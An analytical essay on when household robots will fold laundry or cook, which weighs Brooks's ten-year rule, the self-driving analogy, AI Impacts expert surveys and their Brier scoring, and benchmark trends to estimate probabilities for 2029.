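Brooks writes in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics* that after a laboratory demonstration of a task, the technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement before it is cheap and works 99.9% of the time. He adds that each additional nine takes another ten years, so 99.99% would take at least 20.

In an older interview with the magazine Luckbox, Brooks gave a longer estimate, saying that if nobody had demonstrated something in a laboratory 30 years ago, it was too early to make a practical product of it. The difference between his two estimates depends largely on what counts as the demonstration. A car drove itself for ten miles on a freeway near Munich in 1987, at over 55 miles an hour. Another crossed the United States in 1995 with nobody's hands on the wheel. Google began testing its cars in 2009. If the wait ended when Waymo opened in Phoenix in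 2020, it lasted 33, 25 or 11 years. Benjie Holson, whose list of chores robots completed quickly, told Scientific American that he couldn't buy a ride until 2024, 15 years after Google's first tests.

The Munich drive is evidence that products don't always arrive in the same order as demonstrations. Cars managed a stretch of freeway decades before they could handle a city, yet in 2026 Waymo was driving in cities and had stopped driving on freeways. An ordinary stretch of freeway is easy, but a ten-mile demonstration can avoid harder parts such as construction zones.

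Brooks gives another example, robots that map their surroundings. A 1986 paper made the idea more or less workable, and hundreds of people then spent 20 years trying to make it practical. Mapping from camera images was still not really practical early this century, but cheap graphics chips now make it work at large scale.

Brooks bases the rule on his own experience rather than a complete list of past demonstrations. Slow cases may be easier to remember, especially when somebody promised they would be fast. Famous benchmarks can similarly make progress look faster than it is. The rule is still a useful warning, because Brooks has worked in robotics for almost five decades and has built products himself. But a forecaster should not treat ten years as a minimum for every task.

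### Towels, folding machines and lunch

We can test the rule on laundry. In 2010 researchers at Berkeley had a two-armed robot pick up crumpled towels it had never handled before, find their corners with its cameras, and fold them. It succeeded in all 50 attempts. But each towel took about 25 minutes, so even working day and night the robot would have folded fewer than 60 a day. The wait for a commercial service was about 15 years. Dyna's service, which was running by late 2025, averaged more than 2,000 towels a day, perhaps with several robots.

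Fifty successes in a row is an impressive record of reliability, although it is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 6%. But the robot was too slow to be useful to a laundry. A forecaster in 2010 who was asked when robots would fold towels could have answered "now" if any folding counted, or guessed a date in the 2020s if the folding had to be worth paying for.

However, much of the 15-year wait was for a better way of teaching robots, rather than for steady progress from prototype to product. The Berkeley researchers wrote methods specifically for finding the corners of a towel, while Dyna trains policies on data. The towel case therefore shows that a first success can use a method that never becomes a product, but it is weaker evidence of how long a good method takes to become one.

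Two companies tried to sell folding machines for the home in the meantime. Laundroid, from the Japanese company Seven Dreamers, was a large cabinet that sorted and folded clothes by itself. Its planned price was around $16,000, and it took several minutes per garment. At five minutes each, a load of 30 would have taken two and a half hours. Seven Dreamers went bankrupt in 2019. FoldiMate's machine was faster and had a planned price of just under $1,000, but the owner had to clip each garment onto it. FoldiMate closed around 2021 without bringing the machine to market.

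Both companies had working prototypes when they showed their machines to the public, but neither found a combination of price, speed and effort saved that it could turn into a business. Among today's robots, Isaac 1 costs half what Laundroid would have and is also meant to tidy rooms, so folding alone does not have to justify the price. But its developer still relies on remote workers, and the $449 monthly fee has to cover their wages as well as the robot.

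Starship's delivery robots have been slow to spread even though the technology worked. Each is a box on wheels that carries lunch along the pavement at four miles an hour. Lee visited a university that was using them and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later, he says, the company is far bigger, but the robots are still not everywhere. He doesn't think they needed a major breakthrough. He suspects the company had to make them more reliable and easier to repair, and that people still had to maintain them, which left little profit on each lunch.

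Maintenance and installation matter for other robots too. Understanding AI reports that the price of a robot has historically been well under half the total cost of putting it to work. A general-purpose household robot should need less setup than a factory arm, but somebody still has to repair it. For a forecast of how many homes will have a robot, Starship is a relevant case even if the household robot works perfectly.

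### How much household robots resemble cars

The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins, in an essay that Understanding AI quotes, say that learning for robot manipulation now feels like self-driving did in 2015. They call the recent progress "a real breakthrough". Self-driving had also made real progress by 2015, but people still badly underestimated the remaining work.

*Why Robotics Is a Pre-Paradigm Field* (Tellex and Watkins, 2026) borrows historian of science Thomas Kuhn's idea that a field changes completely once its researchers converge on an organising principle. The title places robotics before that point. If this is right, forecasters should be wary of extrapolating from any one company's method, because a different method may be the one that eventually works. The history of towel folding is consistent with this.

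The comparison is also strong because homes, like roads, contain many kinds of rare situations, and a robot that works most of the time has encountered only the common ones. Lee adds that companies need time to build factories and win regulators' approval. He estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with all the abilities of a person to 100 million or more robots that are cheap and easy to repair. Cotra replies that if production were doubling every year, one should simply extrapolate that growth. Lee accepts that extrapolation would work for manufacturing costs, but says it wouldn't work for how often the robots break down.

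Patel asked Levine, the Physical Intelligence co-founder, why robots would not repeat the slow development of self-driving cars. Most of the reasons Levine gave concern mistakes. He said nobody would let a teenager learn to drive without an adult in the car, but many parents would let a child wash the dishes alone. A robot that drops a plate can clean up and learn from the mistake, while a car that hits somebody cannot try again.

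The arithmetic strongly supports this reply. At the human benchmark rate, about one in a million five-mile drives ends in a serious-injury crash, so a safe car has to avoid serious harm on at least 99.9999% of such trips. A laundry robot that folds 95% of shirts properly may annoy its owner, but it will not hurt anyone. By Brooks's rule, a product that needs only one or two nines of reliability should arrive long before one that needs six.

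Being able to work slowly also helps household robots. A taxi can't drive at a fifth of the normal speed, but a robot can take two hours over the laundry while everyone is at work, and it can stop in the middle of a fold without causing an accident.

A robot that stops when it fails gives a person time to help. Suppose a robot does 50 chores a day and fails at 5% of them, and a remote worker needs four minutes to fix each failure. The robot then needs ten minutes of help a day, so one worker on an eight-hour shift could look after 48 robots. At a 20% failure rate, the same worker could look after only 12. In practice the number would be lower, because many robots would need help at the same time, such as when families want dinner. The robot also has to recognise when it needs help, for example when it has left the hob on.

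Like household robots, Waymo's cars can get advice from a person when they are stuck, but the company still had a long wait between prototype and product. Remote help is less useful for a car, though, because a car on a freeway may have only seconds to react. It is also irrelevant to the pasta question, where it isn't allowed.

Levine's remaining reason is that developers now have better models to start from. In 2009, he says, a developer could build a perception system that did well in a demonstration but poorly in new places. Today's systems handle new places much better. Models trained on text and images also make reasonable guesses about unfamiliar situations. If a sign warns of a slippery floor, such a model can predict what will happen to someone who walks across it, which no self-driving car could have done in 2009. Epoch AI reports that broadly pretrained models are now the default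 for robot manipulation, so most developers are betting on them, as Levine is.

This probably shortens the wait, but Waymo's record is a reason for caution. Waymo belongs to Alphabet, which also owns Google DeepMind, so it has access to good models. In May 2026, one of its cars took a couple through a freeway construction zone in San Francisco. A passenger told CBS News that there were construction signs and flashing lights, and that the car sped up. Even if a model can explain what a sign means when asked, the machine it controls may fail to act on the sign at speed. Levine argues that 2025 was a better year to start than 2009, not that robotics is easier than driving, and he says manipulation is in some ways much harder.

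He also expects companies to start with a narrow job and expand from there. A robot could begin by making coffee and later run the whole café. Waymo similarly started in one area, but a household robot can start even smaller, with a single safe chore. Chris Paxton, a robotics researcher, is also more optimistic than Brooks. In It Can Think's *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?*, written after 1X launched NEO, he expects useful home robots within a couple of years, though he admits that a lot of work remains. The launch announcement he quotes warns customers that "there will be mistakes" and says 1X will use their feedback to improve the robot, whereas a taxi company could not sell rides with that warning.

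### Chores that are still like driving

These replies work well for folding shirts but badly for frying onions, because the comparison with cars is strongest where a mistake can injure somebody and the robot can't make the situation safe just by stopping.

| Task | A bad mistake | Can the robot safely stop and wait? | Resemblance to driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry | A torn shirt | Yes | Weak |
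| Loading a dishwasher | Broken glass | Usually | Weak |
| Dancing alone on a stage | A damaged robot | Usually | Weak |
| Dancing with a partner | The robot falls on somebody | Not if it has to keep its balance | Strong |
| Chopping food near children | A deep cut | Only if it notices the child in time | Strong |
| Boiling and frying | A burn or a fire | Only once the heat is off | Strong |

Companies already seem to treat homes with children as a special case. 1X designed NEO to be light and soft in case it falls, but told the Wall Street Journal that families with young children cannot take part in its first home trials. Many of the households that would most like someone else to cook dinner are therefore among the last where a company would want to test a robot cook.

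Rare accidents would pose a similar problem for cooking robots as for self-driving cars. Suppose a company sells 100,000 robots that each cook one dinner a day, and a robot spills boiling water on somebody once in a million dinners. About 36 people would be scalded each year. To show beforehand, at 95% confidence, that the rate was no higher than this, the company would need three million dinners without such an accident, which would take 1,000 robots more than eight years. Simulation and close calls could provide earlier evidence, and the company could reduce the danger by using an induction hob or keeping people out of the kitchen. It would also need to know how often people scald themselves while cooking. Waymo could take its human crash rates from police reports, but most kitchen burns probably never appear in any official record.

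Most of this wait doesn't apply to the pasta question, because only one robot, at any price, has to succeed in eight kitchens out of ten, and the observer can keep children away from the stove. Driverless cars passed a comparable test in 2007, when six of them finished a 60-mile course through a mock town with other traffic, in a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. A forecaster who had used the date of the first driverless taxi service to predict that result would have been 13 years too late.

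However, the pasta question is stricter than Waymo's business in one respect. Waymo maps an area in detail before carrying passengers there, partly for safety, while the robot must cook in kitchens that were not in its training data. If the question let a developer scan each kitchen and practise there for a week, the robot's situation would be much closer to a Waymo car's, and the chance of a "yes" by 2029 should be higher.

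## How earlier forecasts about physical tasks turned out

The few executives who promised driverless cars by 2021 had a commercial interest in them. AI researchers have left a longer record of forecasts. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has repeatedly asked them when machines will be able to do particular tasks, including folding laundry and writing a school essay. The first ten-year forecasts reached their target date in 2026.

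### What researchers expected in 2016

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the exact wording of 32 tasks. Each of the 352 researchers received a random four of them, so the laundry and essay forecasts came mostly from different people in the same group.

A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year, whether or not it chose to. Half of the researchers gave the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The table shows medians from both halves and the dates Alexander lists from a repeat of the survey in 2022.

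| Task | 50% date, first half | Chance by 2026, second half | 50% date in 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee | Early 2022 | 55% | 2027 | Not reached |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions, without specialised hardware | 2026 | 57.5% | 2027 | Apparently not reached |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | 2026 | 30% | 2032 | Possibly feasible |
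| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades and passes plagiarism detectors | 2023 | 25% | 2025 | Reached in 2023, according to Alexander |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2026 | 50% | 2025 | Reached in 2021, according to Alexander |

The two halves should roughly agree, but their forecasts for some tasks differed widely. The first half gave laundry a 90% chance within ten years, and the second half gave it 55%. The first half gave the essay a 50% chance within seven years, and the second half gave it the same chance within 20. Alexander calls the researchers' accuracy "mind-boggling" and gives the essay as an example, but he uses the first half's date, and the second half's date was 13 years too late.

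Both halves wrongly expected machines to manage laundry before essays. Moravec's paradox is a likely explanation, because a researcher who judges difficulty by human effort will expect laundry to come first.

### How the dates moved

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a late 2019 survey that included some of the 2016 respondents. Forecasts for several near-term milestones had moved earlier by then. Only 45 of the roughly 740 respondents to the 2022 survey had taken part before.

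In 2016 researchers thought robots were five and a half years from doing laundry, and in 2022 they thought five. Both times they thought the running race was ten years away. Alexander compares this to Platt's law, the observation that forecasts of transformative AI always put it about 30 years after the forecast is made. A researcher who has never thought about laundry robots may pick a number that sounds right for a fairly hard problem, and the same number will sound right six years later.

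Across all the milestones, the median shift was three years over the six years between surveys. The date for LEGO moved by only one year and the date for the essay by two. By 2022 the researchers correctly expected the essay before laundry, although after ChatGPT came out, their date for the essay soon proved too late.

Alexander found that nine of the 32 milestones had happened by the time he wrote, all earlier than the median forecast of researchers surveyed in 2022. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early. Some, such as a program beating top poker players in 2019, had happened before the survey. The nine milestones show that researchers underestimated software, but none involved a robot, so they don't show whether researchers underestimated robots too.

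AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 50% dates of 2033 or earlier for laundry, LEGO, the race and the essay. The essay was still on the list because AI Impacts keeps asking about milestones that AI may already have reached. A new physical task, installing the electrical wiring in a new home after a one-sentence instruction, had a 50% date of 2040.

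The journal version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, ranks tasks by how much their forecast dates moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Among the nearer-term tasks in both surveys, LEGO moved earlier by the second-largest amount and laundry by the third-largest, while the race seems to have moved later. Researchers therefore became noticeably more optimistic about tasks that need robot hands, although chatbots got most of the attention that year.

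Forecasts had become more cautious over the longer period since 2016. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those made in 2016, and the expected dates for 15 of them had moved later. The dates for automating surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople had also moved later, but the date for automating AI researchers had moved earlier. This suggests that experience had corrected some of the 2016 bias towards expecting physical work to be easy.

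The latest survey dates from December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the 1,580 researchers surveyed gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The equivalent date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

The researchers gave 2042 for the automation of every task, which taken literally includes cooking dinner and folding a fitted sheet. They gave 2098 for the automation of every occupation, although the two events are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues saw a similar gap in 2023 and suggest that some people may think about physical work only when the question mentions occupations. If so, 2042 is mostly a forecast about software. The researchers also answered before most of the relevant robot results, including the first round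 of Holson's chores.

### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

Patrick Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, scored the forecasts from the first half of the 2016 respondents about six and a half years later. He checked whether anybody had publicly done each task by February 2023. Because "feasible" allows a laboratory a year to do the work, he compared the results with the chance the researchers had given each task of being feasible after five and a half years. He judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks, while the researchers had expected about nine.

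He then calculated a *Brier score*, a standard measure of the accuracy of probabilities. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

The researchers had given only three dates per task, so Levermore rounded down to the nearest probability they had stated, with a minimum of 10%. His verdicts divide as follows.

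| Chance after rounding | Milestones | Reached by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

The resulting score is 0.21. Levermore worried that rounding penalised the researchers unfairly, but rounding made little difference, since drawing straight lines between their dates instead gives about 0.22. He also tested whether they should have expected faster or slower progress overall. They would have scored 0.26 or 0.27 (he gives both) if they had said every task would take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task sooner by the same factor. Both changes make the score worse, so their overall pace was about right.

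The researchers were much worse at judging which tasks would come first. They did no better than somebody who gave the same 28% chance to all 32 milestones, including those for laundry, poker and pop songs. Such a forecast also amounts to nine expected successes, and it would have scored 0.22. Levermore's comparison is more favorable to the researchers, because when he randomly shuffled their forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31. But he shuffled them only once, and the average over all possible shuffles would be about 0.27, which the researchers still beat.

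The score also depends on a few verdicts that people could dispute, and Levermore put the number of milestones reached between 7 and 15. Alexander's main list of successes matches Levermore's but adds the essay. In a second list, Alexander leaves out two that Levermore counts: creating a video of a scene from a new angle, given one short video, and transcribing accented speech in a noisy place. Accepting the essay would raise the score to 0.24, almost as bad as answering 50% every time. Rejecting the other two instead would lower it to 0.16.

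Levermore judged that robots couldn't fold laundry, but that verdict can't affect the researchers' score. Their 50% date fell exactly five and a half years after the survey, so his method gives them 0.25 on laundry either way.

### Too early on robots, too late on language?

Levermore concluded that AI had progressed faster than forecast in writing and coding and more slowly in robotics and games. The first part is well supported. By Alexander's dates, models wrote simple Python code five years earlier than the researchers' 50% date and answered open-ended factual questions four years earlier. The largest error of this kind will probably be in mathematics. The 2016 researchers gave 2051 for matching the best students in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, but a model has already solved nearly all of the research-level problems in FrontierMath Tier 4.

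But not all the language forecasts were too late. Researchers expected machines to run a phone-banking service as well as people by 2022 and to translate as well as a fluent amateur by 2023. Neither Levermore nor Alexander thought AI had done either when they checked.

The 2023 evidence on robots was thin because the list had only three robot tasks, and researchers had thought two of them unlikely to be feasible so soon. Linear interpolation between the forecast dates gives laundry a 50% chance of being feasible by Levermore's cut-off, and LEGO and the race about 14% each. If the three were independent, there was a 37% chance that none would be feasible, so finding none was not very surprising.

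The ten-year forecasts are a better test. The first half of the researchers expected 1.9 of the three robot tasks to be feasible by 2026, and the second half expected 1.4. No robot has met AI Impacts' definition of the laundry task, and none appears able to build whichever LEGO set it is given. The race is harder to judge because a humanoid has beaten the human record over 100 metres, but a 5 km race gives motors much more time to overheat. If a well-funded laboratory could win a 5 km race within a year, one of the three tasks is feasible, somewhat fewer than either group expected. If not, none is, an outcome that had about a 13% chance according to the second half's forecasts and less than 3% according to the first half's.

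The researchers gave a 50% chance that robots would be able to fold laundry by early 2022. How wrong they were depends on what counts as folding laundry.

| Reading of "fold laundry" | When a robot did it | Compared with the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Fold unfamiliar towels at any speed | 2010 | Six years before the survey |
| Fold towels for paying customers | By late 2025 | Nearly four years late |
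| Fold ordinary clothes as well and as fast as a median shop employee | Not by autumn 2026 | More than four years late so far |

AI Impacts used the strictest of these readings, and speed is now the clearest obstacle to meeting it. Today's robots fold even towels and napkins more slowly than people do, and Physical Intelligence's robots take at least ten times as long as people to fold jeans. Alexander's table shortens the wording to folding "as well as the best humans", which makes the task sound even harder.

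The definition of "feasible" makes the question slightly easier. If a robot matched a shop employee in mid-2027, the task would count as having been feasible in mid-2026, just in time for the first half's 90% date. Robots would have to become roughly ten times faster on jeans, and more reliable, in less than a year.

Language milestones can also have later dates when read strictly. The essay has to pass plagiarism detectors, which in 2016 meant software that looks for copied passages. If the phrase also covers AI-writing detectors, ChatGPT's first essays might not qualify, since one such detector still caught nearly all of the ordinary models' excerpts in the experiment with famous authors' styles. On that reading, AI probably reached the essay milestone after 2023, which narrows the gap between writing and folding.

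A gap between software and physical tasks remains. A student could hand in a model's essay in 2023 and expect a decent grade, but nobody can yet buy a robot that folds a mixed load of laundry without help. On the strict wording, the researchers' forecast for laundry was at least four years too early. Their forecasts for several kinds of software were too late by similar or larger amounts. Three robot tasks are too few to justify a fixed correction, such as adding five years to every date for a robot.

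### Forecasts still open

Several people have given dates for household robots, but they are forecasting different events. The table lists the main forecasts and what each would require.

| Source | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Paxton, robotics researcher | Useful home robots | Within a couple of years of NEO's launch |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | Folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee is feasible | 50% by 2027 |
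| Sergey Levine, Physical Intelligence, 2025 | A robot runs a household by itself | Median of 2030 |
| Benjie Holson, roboticist, 2026 | Home robots | At least six years away, so 2032 or later |
| Ken Goldberg, Berkeley, 2025 | Humanoid butlers | Not within ten years |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Wiring a new home from one instruction is feasible | 50% by 2040 |

Paxton could be right even if every other forecast in the table is too optimistic, because a robot that only tidies toys and carries laundry might count as useful. Levine's forecast is for a robot that runs a household, which is much harder because the robot has to cook, clean and notice what needs doing. Anyone who accepts his date should therefore expect robots to do single chores earlier.

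Levine's and Holson's forecasts are more than two years apart, because Levine's 2030 is a median and Holson's 2032 is a minimum. Levine thinks 2030 is about as likely to be too late as too early, while Holson's median must be later than 2032. Holson had predicted at least 15 years until Physical Intelligence completed most of his first list of chores. Levine's forecast is five years out, and researchers also predicted in both 2016 and 2022 that laundry was about five years away. Levine could still be right, since his company has results that nobody had then, but the similarity is a reason to ask what would have to happen by 2027 or 2028 for his date to stay on track.

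The date given by Brooks's ten-year rule depends on which demonstration the ten years are counted from. Counting from Physical Intelligence's folding in an unfamiliar home, which Epoch AI described in February 2026, a cheap robot that folds clothes correctly 99.9% of the time should arrive no earlier than about 2036. Counting from the Berkeley towel robot in 2010, such a robot could have arrived as early as 2020.

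Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years for mass production begins even later, once a humanoid prototype has all of a person's abilities. His estimate is compatible with Levine's, since one robot could run a household in 2030 while most homes still had none in 2045.

The forecasting website Metaculus has a question about when general AI will arrive. As Alexander describes it, the system must answer expert questions, pass programming interviews and assemble a Lego set, among other things. In late July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions on general AI showed a forecast of October 2032 for this one. A system can't meet all the requirements before it meets each one, so these forecasters should expect AI to be able to assemble the Lego set by then at the latest. However, they may have thought mostly about the other requirements, as AI Impacts' respondents may have done when asked about "every task".

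### What the forecasters know and what they want

Company founders have the best information. Levine can see how often his robots fail in unpublished tests and how much the latest recordings helped. But he also needs investors and engineers, who are more likely to back or join a company if its product is five years away rather than 25. Even a founder who ignores these pressures is likely to give an early date, because people who expect household robots in 2050 rarely start companies to build them now.

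Academics have such interests too. Goldberg co-founded a company that sells robots built with the conventional engineering he recommends. Brooks has built robot products for decades, so he knows how long the last failures take to fix, but he also has a public reputation as a sceptic. A forecast that something won't happen for ten years can't be proved too optimistic until those years have passed, while a forecast of an early date can fail embarrassingly soon. Caution is therefore safer for a forecaster's reputation, though not necessarily more accurate.

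AI Impacts' respondents have little to gain from their answers, which are anonymous, and less reason to think hard about them. A specialist in image recognition might have received the laundry question by chance, and the large gaps between answers to differently worded questions suggest that many people made up a number on the spot. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may lack skill in forecasting. Portfolio adds that the latest sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents.

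Metaculus scores every forecast and gives more weight to people with good records, but few of its forecasters have hands-on experience with robots. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the site, 56 of them about AI. It compared Metaculus forecasts with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula that estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened before. The forecasts beat the formula on AI questions, but by about 30% less than on questions in general. The AI questions may have been harder, and most of them probably weren't about robots.

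Repeated forecasts from the same people would help to distinguish forecasts based on new evidence from those repeated out of habit. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a Forecasting Research Institute project that surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public every month. Anyone can see if a panel member says "five years" every year, which is much harder with AI Impacts' surveys because their samples change.

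Similarly, Holson's forecast deserves extra weight because he published his reasons in advance. Readers can see which results changed his mind and judge whether those results justified moving his date by nine years. Levine gave his five-year estimate in a conversation, and nobody outside his company can check the test results behind it.

Companies also make forecasts when they decide what to sell. 1X has an incentive to present NEO as a capable household robot, yet it plans to block cooking at first and to use remote operators for many other chores. Weave also uses remote operators, for difficult folds. These decisions raise costs or lose customers, so they are probably better evidence of what the companies expect from their robots in the next year or two than what their founders say in interviews. They are much weaker evidence about 2029, because a software update can change what the robots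 are allowed to do.

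## Estimating the chance for laundry, cooking and dancing

Founders, academics and survey respondents can all be biased or careless, so it helps to check their predicted dates against measurements. Robotics has few repeated measurements, mainly because testing robots is expensive, but by late 2026 there were enough to estimate roughly how fast success rates rise.

### How fast robots improve

METR measures AI systems by their *time horizon*, the length of task a system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared horizons on several kinds of task. In mathematics, science and software, horizons were about 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. On tests of operating a computer with a mouse and keyboard, they were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. Tesla's self-driving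 system improved most slowly, with a horizon that doubled about every 20 months. Over three years, a horizon grows about 3.5 times at Tesla's pace, compared with 512 times if it doubles every four months.

METR based the Tesla figure on a website where owners report how far their cars drive before a person has to take over. It converted miles into minutes by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If takeovers happen at random once an hour on average, the car completes half of its 42-minute drives without a takeover. Owners may use the system only where they expect it to work well, which would make the horizon look longer. METR considers it a bigger problem that Waymo, which is probably far ahead of Tesla, doesn't publish the necessary data, so the 20-month figure covers only Tesla.

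Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), the web summary of the AI institute's yearly report on AI progress, says that robots succeed in "only 12% of real household tasks", compared with 89.4% in simulation on a benchmark called RLBench. The full chapter, in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), describes both tests as simulations, so the 12% is not a success rate in people's homes, though it is easy to misread as one. It is the winning score in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, where a simulated robot does chores in a simulated house. The chores are "real" in that researchers chose them by asking people what they wanted robots to do.

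The tasks therefore differ mostly in length. RLBench has 18 tasks, such as picking up or stacking objects. The chores in the 2025 contest averaged between six and seven minutes when a person steered the robot. To succeed at a chore, the robot had to meet every condition. The winner met about 26% of the conditions but finished only 12.4% of the chores.

A year later, the best team finished 48.2%. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), who placed second, report the official results in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*. A Huawei team with the same name as the 2026 winner reached 7.6% in 2025, according to Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard*.

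Stanford's *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge* (2026) had 100 chores, up from 50 in 2025. The new chores seem to have been easier, since He and colleagues finished 43.8% of them in their own tests and 38.1% of the old ones. But the organisers also cut the time limit from 2 times the human time to 1.5 times. The fairest comparison uses the public versions of the 50 old chores, on which the 2025 winner scored 11.2%, less than a third of He and colleagues' 38.1%, even with the longer time limit. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), by another team, claims 41.4% on the same chores.

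Some of this improvement may be hard to repeat. The 2025 winners concluded that they had trained their model too briefly, so they spent much of 2026 training it for longer. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new model met 37% of the conditions on the old chores, up from 26%, but the team fell to ninth place. The contest also requires little transfer. Teams receive 200 recordings of every chore, and *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), the team's report on its 2025 entry, says that the test had no new tasks or unfamiliar types of object.

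Better language models could also speed up robotics. Larchenko and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra control the robot on 14 chores that their own policy did badly. Astra met 64% of the chores' conditions, compared with 11% for the policy. They had picked these chores because Astra did better on them in trials, so the comparison favors it. Anthropic finds that newer language models are better at supervising robot policies, although supervision still lowers performance on tasks the policy can do alone.

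This kind of control is still slow and expensive. He and colleagues cite a system in which Astra completed 37% of the 2026 chores. Preparation and execution together took more than 400 minutes per chore, while a person steering the robot needed about six minutes.

Following one company's models over time is harder. In a simulated benchmark run by NVIDIA, Physical Intelligence's π0 succeeded in 27 of 420 attempts (6.4%), and a later variant, π0-FAST, in 98 of 420 (23.3%). NVIDIA says its ranking of policies closely matches a ranking from real robots, but success rates on real robots could still differ from those in simulation. Ultra, a company whose robots pack online orders, reports in Physical Intelligence's post on customers that its success rate was higher with π0.6 than with π0.5. The axis of Ultra's chart runs from 85% to 100%, which makes the gain look large. Ultra also reports a full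 shift in which the robot worked by itself 96.4% of the time.

*Odds* are better than percentages for comparing these speeds, because going from 50% to 59% is usually much easier than going from 90% to 99%. A robot's odds are its success rate divided by its failure rate, so 50% is odds of 1, 80% is 4, 90% is 9 and 99% is 99. Once a robot is fairly reliable, doubling its odds roughly halves its failures.

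Using odds also lets us include Tesla. Ho (2025) points out in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* that METR's software horizon shrinks from an hour to about 15 minutes if the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. That makes the required odds four times as high and the horizon about a quarter as long. So on a task of fixed length, the odds of success should roughly double each time the horizon doubles.

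| Measurement | Change | Odds doubled about every |
|---|---|---|
| Figure's package sorting | 70% to 95% in about three months | Month |
| BEHAVIOR, the 50 old chores (simulated) | 11.2% to 38.1% in a year | 5 months |
| RLBench (simulated) | 48% to 89.4% in about three years | 11 months |
| Tesla's self-driving | Horizon doubled every 20 months | 20 months |

Progress was fastest where one company worked on one narrow job, and slowest on open roads. Progress on chores in unfamiliar homes probably falls in between, but nobody has published a trend for it.

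### The waiting-time rule

If robots have never done a task, forecasters have no success rate to extrapolate, but they can use how long researchers have been trying. Suppose researchers have worked on the task for *T* years without solving it. If today is equally likely to be any point between the first attempt and the eventual success, the chance of success in the next *t* years is *t*/(*T* + *t*).

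If robots have failed at a chore for 15 years and somebody solves it within the next three, the whole wait will have lasted at most 18 years, and today must be in its last sixth. The chance of that is one in six, or 17%, if today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the wait. Laplace's rule of succession, applied to 15 years of failure, gives 16%.

The estimate depends heavily on the starting year. For cooking, counting from Heinrich Ernst's work on manipulation in 1961 gives a 4% chance over the next three years, while counting from the robot that sautéed shrimp in 2024 gives about 50%.

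The rule also treats every year alike, although far more people now work on household robots than in 2010. One remedy is to count effort instead of years. If effort doubles every five years, developers will do about half as much work in the next three years as in all previous years combined, and the chance becomes 34%. If it doubles every two years, the chance is 65%. Nobody seems to have measured effort on laundry or cooking, so these figures only show how much the estimate depends on the assumed growth rate.

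### The odds rule

Where robots sometimes succeed, a forecaster can extrapolate the odds of success. Physical Intelligence's policies averaged 52% on Holson's chores in December 2025, or odds of about 1.08 to 1. If the odds double every six months, which is close to the rate on the old BEHAVIOR chores, they would be 16 times as high after two years. That is about 17.3 to 1, or a success rate of 94.5%. At this assumed rate, the policies would reach 99% after 3.3 years and 99.9% after 4.9.

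At half that speed, 99% takes 6.5 years and 99.9% takes 9.8. The table gives the dates, with Tesla's pace as a third case.

| Success rate | Odds double every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Mid-2027 | Early 2029 | Early 2031 |
| 99% | Spring 2029 | Mid-2032 | Late 2036 |
| 99.9% | Late 2030 | Late 2035 | Spring 2042 |

These dates are for chores and objects like those the policies trained on. They are also too early if success rates vary widely around the 52% average. Suppose half the chores have a success rate of 90% and the other half 14%. If the odds of success double every six months, these rates would rise to 99% and 72% in two years. The average would then be 86%, instead of the 94.5% it would be if every chore started at 52%.

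Each of the three estimates below starts from a base rate, expressed as odds, and multiplies those odds by a factor for each piece of evidence. A factor of 4 means the evidence is four times as likely if the answer is yes as if it is no. The factors are judgements, and readers who disagree with one can replace it and recalculate.

### Mixed laundry in unfamiliar homes

This estimate uses the strict criterion from earlier, which requires a 90% success rate in 20 unfamiliar homes by the end of 2029. The first step is to estimate the chance that a robot able to meet it will exist by then.

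The wait had begun by 2010, when Berkeley's robot folded towels. That was 16 years ago, and about three years remain in the forecast period, so the waiting-time rule gives a probability of 3/19, or about 16%.

| Step | Odds multiplied by | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Start: 16 years without success | – | 16% |
| Much more effort now than in most of those years | 3 | 36% |
| Robots already fold most garments, some of them in an unfamiliar home | 4 | 69% |
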